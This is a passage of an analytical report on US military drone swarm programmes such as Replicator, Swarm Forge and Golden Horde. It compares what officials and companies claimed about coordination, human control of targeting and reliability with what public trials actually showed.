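In July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea built one of the boats and its rival Saronic built the other. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

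After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Reuters doesn't identify the paused contract as the ACT contract. An L3Harris executive said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

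That is a reasonable defence, since tests are supposed to expose faults. But the boats were much further from being able to carry out a coordinated attack than Replicator's deadline implied. Manson writes that the people running the programme weren't yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel, let alone having it carry out an attack plan alongside others.

### Replicator changes hands

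In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Lieutenant General Frank Donovan. According to DroneXL's (2025) summary of the newspaper's findings, one BlackSea boat had drifted after its steering failed, and target-recognition software on uncrewed boats had failed during drills. The Pentagon had considered about a dozen systems, and three were still in development when it selected them.

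Ten months after it announced the ACT contracts, the Pentagon had also not found reliable software for commanding drones made by different companies. Responsible Statecraft, quoting the same Journal report, says that some systems were too expensive or too slow to build in the numbers required.

DAWG is part of US Special Operations Command and had two years to produce prototypes ready for operations. Defense One (2026) called it "essentially a re-branding", though the new group did put more emphasis on how people would command drones from different makers.

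### Three armed drones at Camp Blanding

The swarm demonstrations that followed were much smaller than Replicator's original ambition.

| Event | Physical drones | Operators | Target decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army exercise in the Pacific, announced December 2025 | At least 20 | One shown selecting targets | The operator designated four vehicles |
| Camp Blanding, Florida, 8 January 2026 | Four, including three strike drones | One | The operator picked each target and authorised the attack |
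| Swarm Forge "Crucible", planned for June 2026 | At least four per swarm | "Minimal operator intervention" | "Meaningful human command" |

At Camp Blanding, troops launched small drones at a column of inflatable tanks. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that one drone led three others, whose targets exploded almost simultaneously. "Kinetic" here means the drones carried live explosives. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project to develop ways to fight with and against AI.

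Auterion, which supplied the software, mentions only three drones in its press release, *Swarm Forge Program* (2026). The fourth was probably the leader, and it may have been unarmed, since DefenseScoop reported that only some of the drones carried explosives. Army Recognition's *Auterion Conducts First U.S. Kinetic Drone Swarm Strike Controlled by Single Operator* (2026) dates the test to 13 January, but that is the date of the press release.

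The operator clicked on each of the three targets, according to David Hambling's Forbes article, republished by BitcoinEthereumNews as *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*. Army Recognition adds that the operator authorised lethal force and the software then handled navigation, spacing and the final approach. A person therefore chose every target, which was not clearly true of the Golden Horde bombs.

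How the drones coordinated is less clear. DefenseScoop describes a leader guiding the others, but Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, told Hambling that the drones share which targets they are heading for and "organise themselves" to attack in order of priority. A defence official didn't tell DefenseScoop whether the test used AI.

Meier also said that if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. With three armed drones and three targets, a drone that took over another's target would have had to abandon its own. All three targets exploded, so the drones probably didn't use this feature in the test.

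An operator might not be able to stop an attack once it has started. Meier said the operator can arm and disarm the whole swarm at will, but also that each drone will try to hit its target "even if all communication is lost". If someone walked up to a target while an enemy was jamming the radios, an order to disarm might not reach the drones.

The official said the test used three types of drone, but Hambling describes a single design. If Hambling is right, the test didn't check whether drones from different makers could work together. Auterion had shown that they could in an earlier demonstration, by putting its own software on drones from several makers. Using the same software on every drone avoids much of the translation problem, but makes the buyer dependent on one software company. Auterion's answer is to deposit its code with a third party, so that customers can maintain it whatever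 happens to the company.

Auterion has flown larger groups without live warheads. In *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, Rozouvan reports a flight of at least 20 drones at the Army exercise. In the published image, an operator marks four vehicles on a screen, and the drones then attack them independently. Meier said the software could support hundreds of drones, but the largest number Rozouvan reports from a demonstration is 20.

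### What Swarm Forge asked for next

In early 2026, seven months after Replicator's deadline, the Pentagon invited companies to bring swarms to a field test called Crucible, scheduled for 22–26 June and meant to become a quarterly event. In the invitation, the Pentagon acknowledged that the United States "lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use cheap, coordinated robots in large numbers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026).

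Each swarm needed at least four drones. The Pentagon wanted command and control that worked across drones from several vendors, not just different models from one company. It also wanted decentralised control, so that losing one drone wouldn't stop the rest.

The invitation called for "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions, including ones to find, fix and finish (normally meaning attack) a target. It also required the swarm to remain under "meaningful human command". Both requirements could be met if a person approves the target and the swarm does everything else, or if a person only starts the mission. In August 2025, a military official had told Defense One (2025) that autonomous targeting and firing was "not protocol right now", but "eventually we're going to have to get there".

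The Pentagon also wanted to be able to change target-recognition settings during a mission, including the confidence threshold, which is the score an object must reach before the software labels it a target. Suppose a valley contains 10 tanks and 200 tractors. With a threshold of 90 percent, the software might flag six tanks and one tractor. At 70 percent, it might flag nine tanks and 12 tractors, so most of the flagged objects would be tractors. An operator could still check each object and reject the tractors, but that takes time and conflicts with the aim of minimal intervention.

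### Orders by voice

On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, DAWG and the Navy announced a contest worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into tasks for a group of vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes increasingly difficult rounds, with companies dropping out if they fail one. The announcement didn't specify how many physical vehicles a winning system must control.

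Donovan wanted commanders to use plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". At Fort Campbell, CCAST's commander had done much of that clicking and had a higher workload when preparing new orders. Speech could save time and would leave a soldier's hands and eyes free. But Breaking Defense points out that voice systems lag behind text ones and that battlefields are noisy. The software also has to turn the words into a workable plan for several vehicles.

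Suppose a commander says, "Watch the harbour until dawn, stay out of the shipping lane and report any patrol boats." The software has to do the following:

1. Turn the sound into words.
2. Pick out the task, place, time limit, restriction and type of vessel.
3. Find the harbour and shipping lane on a map.
4. Choose suitable vehicles and divide the watch among them.
5. Show the plan to the commander, then send it in a form that each vehicle can use.

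A menu limits the orders a commander can give, but it also prevents some misunderstandings. "Take out the boat by the pier" could mean destroying an enemy vessel or sending a friendly drone boat out to sea. Reading the order back wouldn't help, because the commander would hear the same words and approve them. A safer system would mark the boat on the map and prompt the commander to confirm an attack.

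TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports that SpaceX and xAI entered the six-month contest. *OpenAI Ventures into Military Tech with Drone Control Challenge* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI worked with two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected, and that its role was to convert voice commands into instructions. An error in that conversion could change which boat the swarm attacks.

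Donovan said the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. That standard is demanding for a swarm of hundreds, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander could understand why the software chose a boat without having had a chance to reject that choice.

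## What the announcements claimed and what the trials showed

L3Harris and Anduril advertised software for thousands of vehicles before anyone had shown it working at that scale. Real vehicles flew, sailed or drove in the earlier trials, but that doesn't prove every claim in the press releases. As with drone light shows, video alone can't show whether the vehicles were coordinating.

### Five tests for a claim of collective autonomy

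1. Did the vehicles coordinate on board, or did a central computer do it for them? A group under a central computer can still have collective autonomy, since no human is directing each vehicle. Onboard coordination rules out a script and means that losing one ground computer need not stop the group.
2. Were the vehicles physical? Simulated drones don't collide or lose messages behind a building unless an engineer programs them to. Using real ones rules out a result that depends on those omissions.
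3. Did the group respond to something unplanned? Testers may stage the event, provided nobody has loaded it into the vehicles beforehand. This rules out a timetable. A crash isn't enough by itself, because the other vehicles have to do something about it.
4. Was there an opponent or jamming? If so, the result didn't depend on clear radio links and passive targets.
5. Did the organisers report repeated runs and failures? This rules out a lucky run, or the best of many. A system that works half the time has a 94 percent chance of producing at least one good video in four attempts.

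Even an honestly reported series of successes can be weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that works only 37 percent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding three times in a row. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system works at least 95 percent of the time, a team needs 59 successes in a row. The Perdix team had flown its drones more than 500 times before the China Lake test and may well have had enough data to estimate their reliability, but the Pentagon didn't publish an estimate.

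In the table, "none reported" means the public accounts describe no such event. "Not public" means the organisers must know the answer but haven't released it.

| Trial | Where the coordination happened | Physical vehicles | Response to the unplanned | Opponent or jamming | Repeated runs and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCUST, 2015–16 | Drones shared data; method not public | About 30 | None reported | None reported | Several flights; failures not public |
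| Fifty-aircraft flight, 2015 | On board, but only follow-the-leader | 50 | A person removed a faulty aircraft | None reported | Build-up flights and faults published |
| Perdix, 2016 | On board, according to the Pentagon; algorithm not public | 103 | Several drones crashed; the group's response is not public | None reported | Failure rate not public |
| CARACaS, 2016 | On board | 4 | The group sent another boat after a second intruder | Staged intruders; no jamming reported | A month of trials; error rates not public |
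| Project Convergence, 2020 | No division of work described | 6 small drones, then 2 more | None reported for the small drones | None reported | One missed shot reported; number of runs not public |
| Golden Horde, 2020–21 | On board | 2, 4 and 6 bombs | The bombs identified a pop-up target and later accepted a new one | A GPS jammer to detect; no air defences reported | Three tests, including a published failure |
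| OFFSET, final experiment, 2021 | Central programs on the ground | 174 for one team | Software handled some faults and people the rest | Simulated enemies; no jamming of the swarm reported | Both teams published faults |

None of the seven passes every test. Golden Horde comes closest, but it used no more than six identical bombs. The jammer was there for the bombs to find, and nobody reported that it disrupted their radios. CODE, DARPA's project for aircraft that lose contact, faced harsher conditions than any trial in the table, though its organisers simulated the jamming.

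The teams with the simplest or most centralised coordination published the most about their problems. The Naval Postgraduate School's aircraft only followed a leader, and its engineers reported lost messages and launch delays in detail. The Pentagon made a much bolder claim for Perdix and released far less evidence. Engineers writing a conference paper have a reason to describe the faults they had to fix, but a press office usually doesn't.

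One anecdote supports the claim that the Perdix drones weren't following a script, though it doesn't show how well they divided their work. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, someone asked for a flight plan for each drone when the tests began. The drones worked out their own paths in the air, so the planners had to think in terms of a "box" for the whole group instead.

### What a count of vehicles leaves out

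The size of the Perdix swarm was neither new nor the hardest part of the demonstration. Air forces flew larger formations in the Second World War. Joyce (2020), in *Swarm Robotics: What Will it Look Like?*, gives the example of 108 B-17s dropping 648 bombs so that two would hit the target. Their pilots held formation and coordinated by radio. In a War on the Rocks op-ed excerpted by CNAS (2015), Scharre noted that Harvard researchers had already built a swarm of over a thousand simple robots that worked together to create simple formations.

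Large numbers of drones can hide a lack of coordination. Suppose 100 drones watch 50 points, two at each, and cannot adapt to losses. If 20 crash at random, only about two points will lose both drones. The rest will still be watched, which a spectator could mistake for the "self-healing" that the Pentagon claimed for Perdix. A better test would remove both drones from one point and time how long the others took to replace them.

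For Project Convergence, the Army instead counted the technologies it tested. It tested 34 in 2020 and more than 110 systems over seven weeks in 2021, according to Aviation Week. General James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, told reporters in 2021 that he had seen "exponential progress since last year" in how fast and how far the Army could move data, Defense One reported. The reported remarks contain no measurements, and measurements from two yearly events couldn't establish exponential growth anyway, because a straight line would fit two points equally well.

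Organisers understandably publish drone counts, which anyone can understand and a video can partly confirm. Measuring coordination takes more work, but they could report how many tasks the group still completed after losing a tenth of its vehicles, or how many orders a person had to give for each completed task.

### Goals written as results

The Office of Naval Research headlined its 2014 announcement of the James River trial "Navy's Autonomous Swarmboats Can Overwhelm Adversaries". In the trial, the boats escorted a ship and encircled a single suspicious vessel. They didn't fight anyone, so the headline described what the Navy hoped the boats could do.

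The Air Force Research Laboratory also claimed more in its Golden Horde fact sheet than its flight announcements support. It said the programme had tested a weapon whose radios let the bombs defeat targets "while resisting attrition", meaning that the group can absorb losses. Its announcements of the three flights don't mention any bombs being lost. The software may have been able to handle losses, and the engineers may have tested this in simulation, but nobody has publicly shown it in flight.

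Journalists can add to the exaggeration. Mind Matters (2021) quotes a *Wired* article saying that several dozen drones and ground robots near Seattle in August 2020 had instructions to "find—and eliminate—enemy combatants when necessary". This was probably an OFFSET experiment, in which case the combatants were most likely printed tags.

### What "successful" meant

In December 2020, two Golden Horde bombs chose their targets but hit neither because someone had loaded the wrong software. Colonel Garry Haase, who directed the Air Force Research Laboratory's munitions work, called the test a "successful Golden Horde demonstration" in the laboratory's announcement. The laboratory explained the fault plainly in the same announcement.

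Whether Haase was right depends on the aim of the flight. The announcement doesn't list success criteria set beforehand, which would have settled the question.

Critics can be imprecise too. In *Drone swarms*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Maaike Verbruggen (2021), a researcher on military technology in Brussels, wrote that the mission failed "as the wrong target was bombed". The bombs did miss the targets they had selected, but they flew to a failsafe location that people had chosen for this kind of fault. "Wrong target" suggests instead that the software mistook one object for another.

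Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also use the word in their independent study for the UN disarmament institute, writing that the Perdix project culminated in "successful testing" in 2016. They cite two sources. One is a news agency story from May 2015, 17 months before the test, so it can't be evidence of the outcome. The other is a 2017 book from a Stockholm peace research institute, which Verbruggen co-wrote. The UN study's wording shouldn't count as separate confirmation of the Pentagon's claim.

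### The sceptics' case

Much of the doubt concerns how easy the conditions were. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, writes that the few outdoor demonstrations assumed good communications, relied on outside aids such as GPS, and either simplified the surroundings or used a smaller swarm. She cites a document from the Office of Naval Research, which sponsored LOCUST and CARACaS, so this was partly the Navy's own assessment.

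Her description fits most of the trials in the table. In the Navy's 2017 dogfight, for instance, each aircraft received its opponents' GPS positions. The main exception is OFFSET's final experiment, two years after her paper, which involved large numbers of vehicles in a mock town with real wind and failing networks. The organisers still simplified the enemy by using printed tags.

In her 2021 article, Verbruggen calls the displays so far, including Perdix, "proto-swarms" at best. She writes that the drones in today's formations don't communicate with one another or adapt. This contradicts the Pentagon's account of Perdix, and she offers no test data to refute that account. She also writes that the Perdix drones "made decisions without human help", which is hard to reconcile with her general description. Her stricter label is fair given the thin evidence, but that evidence doesn't prove that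 the drones failed to coordinate.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli take a more moderate view. They accept that swarms have done narrow tasks, such as flying in formation, searching an area or patrolling a perimeter. But they call the technology "rather brittle" and consider the move from a controlled site to a battlefield an unsolved problem. Their advisers included Timothy Chung, who led the fifty-aircraft project and then managed OFFSET, but they published in 2020, before OFFSET's final experiment and the first Golden Horde drop.

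US government reviewers were still cautious after both. In 2023, GAO described most uses of drone swarms as "relatively simple" and said that tracking many drones in uncontrolled surroundings was a significant challenge. This assessment came from a two-page technology brief, mainly about civilian uses, which GAO states is not an audit. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service still expected military swarming to need further advances. The two agencies probably relied on much the same public record as everyone else, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate inspections of test data would be.

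Sceptics also point out that few swarm programmes produced anything that entered service. The Pentagon has this problem well beyond swarms. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) examined seven rapid-prototyping programmes that had started with immature technology, and none was ready for production or fielding when it ended. A swarm's failure to enter service may therefore be due as much to how the Pentagon buys weapons as to the swarm itself.

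### The defenders' case

Engineers rarely test everything at once, because they wouldn't know what caused a failure. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the first Project Convergence, said beforehand that "some technologies will not work" and that the Army would apply the lessons in later years (U.S. Army, *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes*). Golden Horde followed this approach. Its first test used only two bombs, which Verbruggen objected to, but within six months the team had corrected the software and dropped four, then six.

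This is a strong defence of any single demonstration, but it doesn't show that the parts will work together. Jamming, bad weather, large numbers of drones, mixed vehicles and a moving enemy can occur in 32 combinations, including none of them, and testing each difficulty alone covers five. Some difficulties are worse together. For example, jamming that causes a few missed messages among four drones could leave a hundred with conflicting lists of which drone is doing what.

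Research on swarm software gives the defenders some support. Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025) report in *Towards applied swarm robotics* that researchers have studied control software design thoroughly and found many approaches that work. If they are right, much of the remaining risk lies in getting swarms to work outside the laboratory, and field trials are the way to reduce it.

Like OFFSET, many industrial projects with several robots relied on central programs, according to *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* (Schranz, Umlauft and colleagues, 2020). A central program is a weakness if an enemy can cut its links, but it can be a sensible choice for a first large trial.

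The effect of secrecy is harder to judge, because secret tests may have gone better than the public ones. In a primer for the Lowy Institute, Verbruggen explains that decentralised swarms resist electronic attack best but give humans less control. A military with such a swarm would have good reason not to publish how much jamming the swarm can survive.

They may also have gone worse, so outsiders can't use them as evidence for either side. Secrecy doesn't explain every gap, because the Naval Postgraduate School and both OFFSET teams published faults in military-funded systems. Auditors with security clearances could check the rest and publish a conclusion without the technical details.

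### Did the technology move into later work?

Two outlets covering the same talk gave different accounts of Golden Horde's future. In November 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Golden Horde and Skyborg, a project to build software for piloting drones, were both "graduating" into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. DefenseScoop's *AFRL's Skyborg program gearing up for final software demonstration* reported the move only for Skyborg and said that Golden Horde was winding down.

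DefenseScoop's version fits Kristen Baldwin's words better. The Air Force technology official said Skyborg's technology was "transitioning right into" the new programme, but described only lessons from Golden Horde going into Colosseum, the simulation environment. Her account is consistent with what General Arnold Bunch told reporters in June 2021. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said Golden Horde would not immediately become a programme of record, though it might later, and that parts of it might be useful in other weapons.

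Baldwin had also told a House subcommittee that the Air Force's Vanguard projects, which included both, "have succeeded" as a model for speeding up such moves. At the time, none of the first three projects had moved, though Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they were due to in 2023.

CARACaS is the clearest example of technology moving from demonstrations into regular use. By the end of 2020, the Navy was starting to use it on target boats, with less collective autonomy than the patrol boats had shown in 2016.

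LOCUST's drone, the Coyote, received further contracts, but there is no public evidence that they included the LOCUST coordination software. The fifty-aircraft flight contributed mainly experience to OFFSET, including Chung's own. No service appears to have announced adopting Perdix, despite the plan the Department of Defense described in 2017.

The most recent claim comes from Project Convergence. In August 2026, Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reported that the Army's new command network had proved effective at the latest exercise, according to military leaders, and would soon go to larger units. The same month, GAO warned that gaps in the schedule and cost information for the Army's network modernisation could put soldiers' access to secure communications at risk. Both concern a network that connects commanders, sensors and weapons,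 which could carry a swarm's reports but wouldn't enable the drones to divide a search among themselves.
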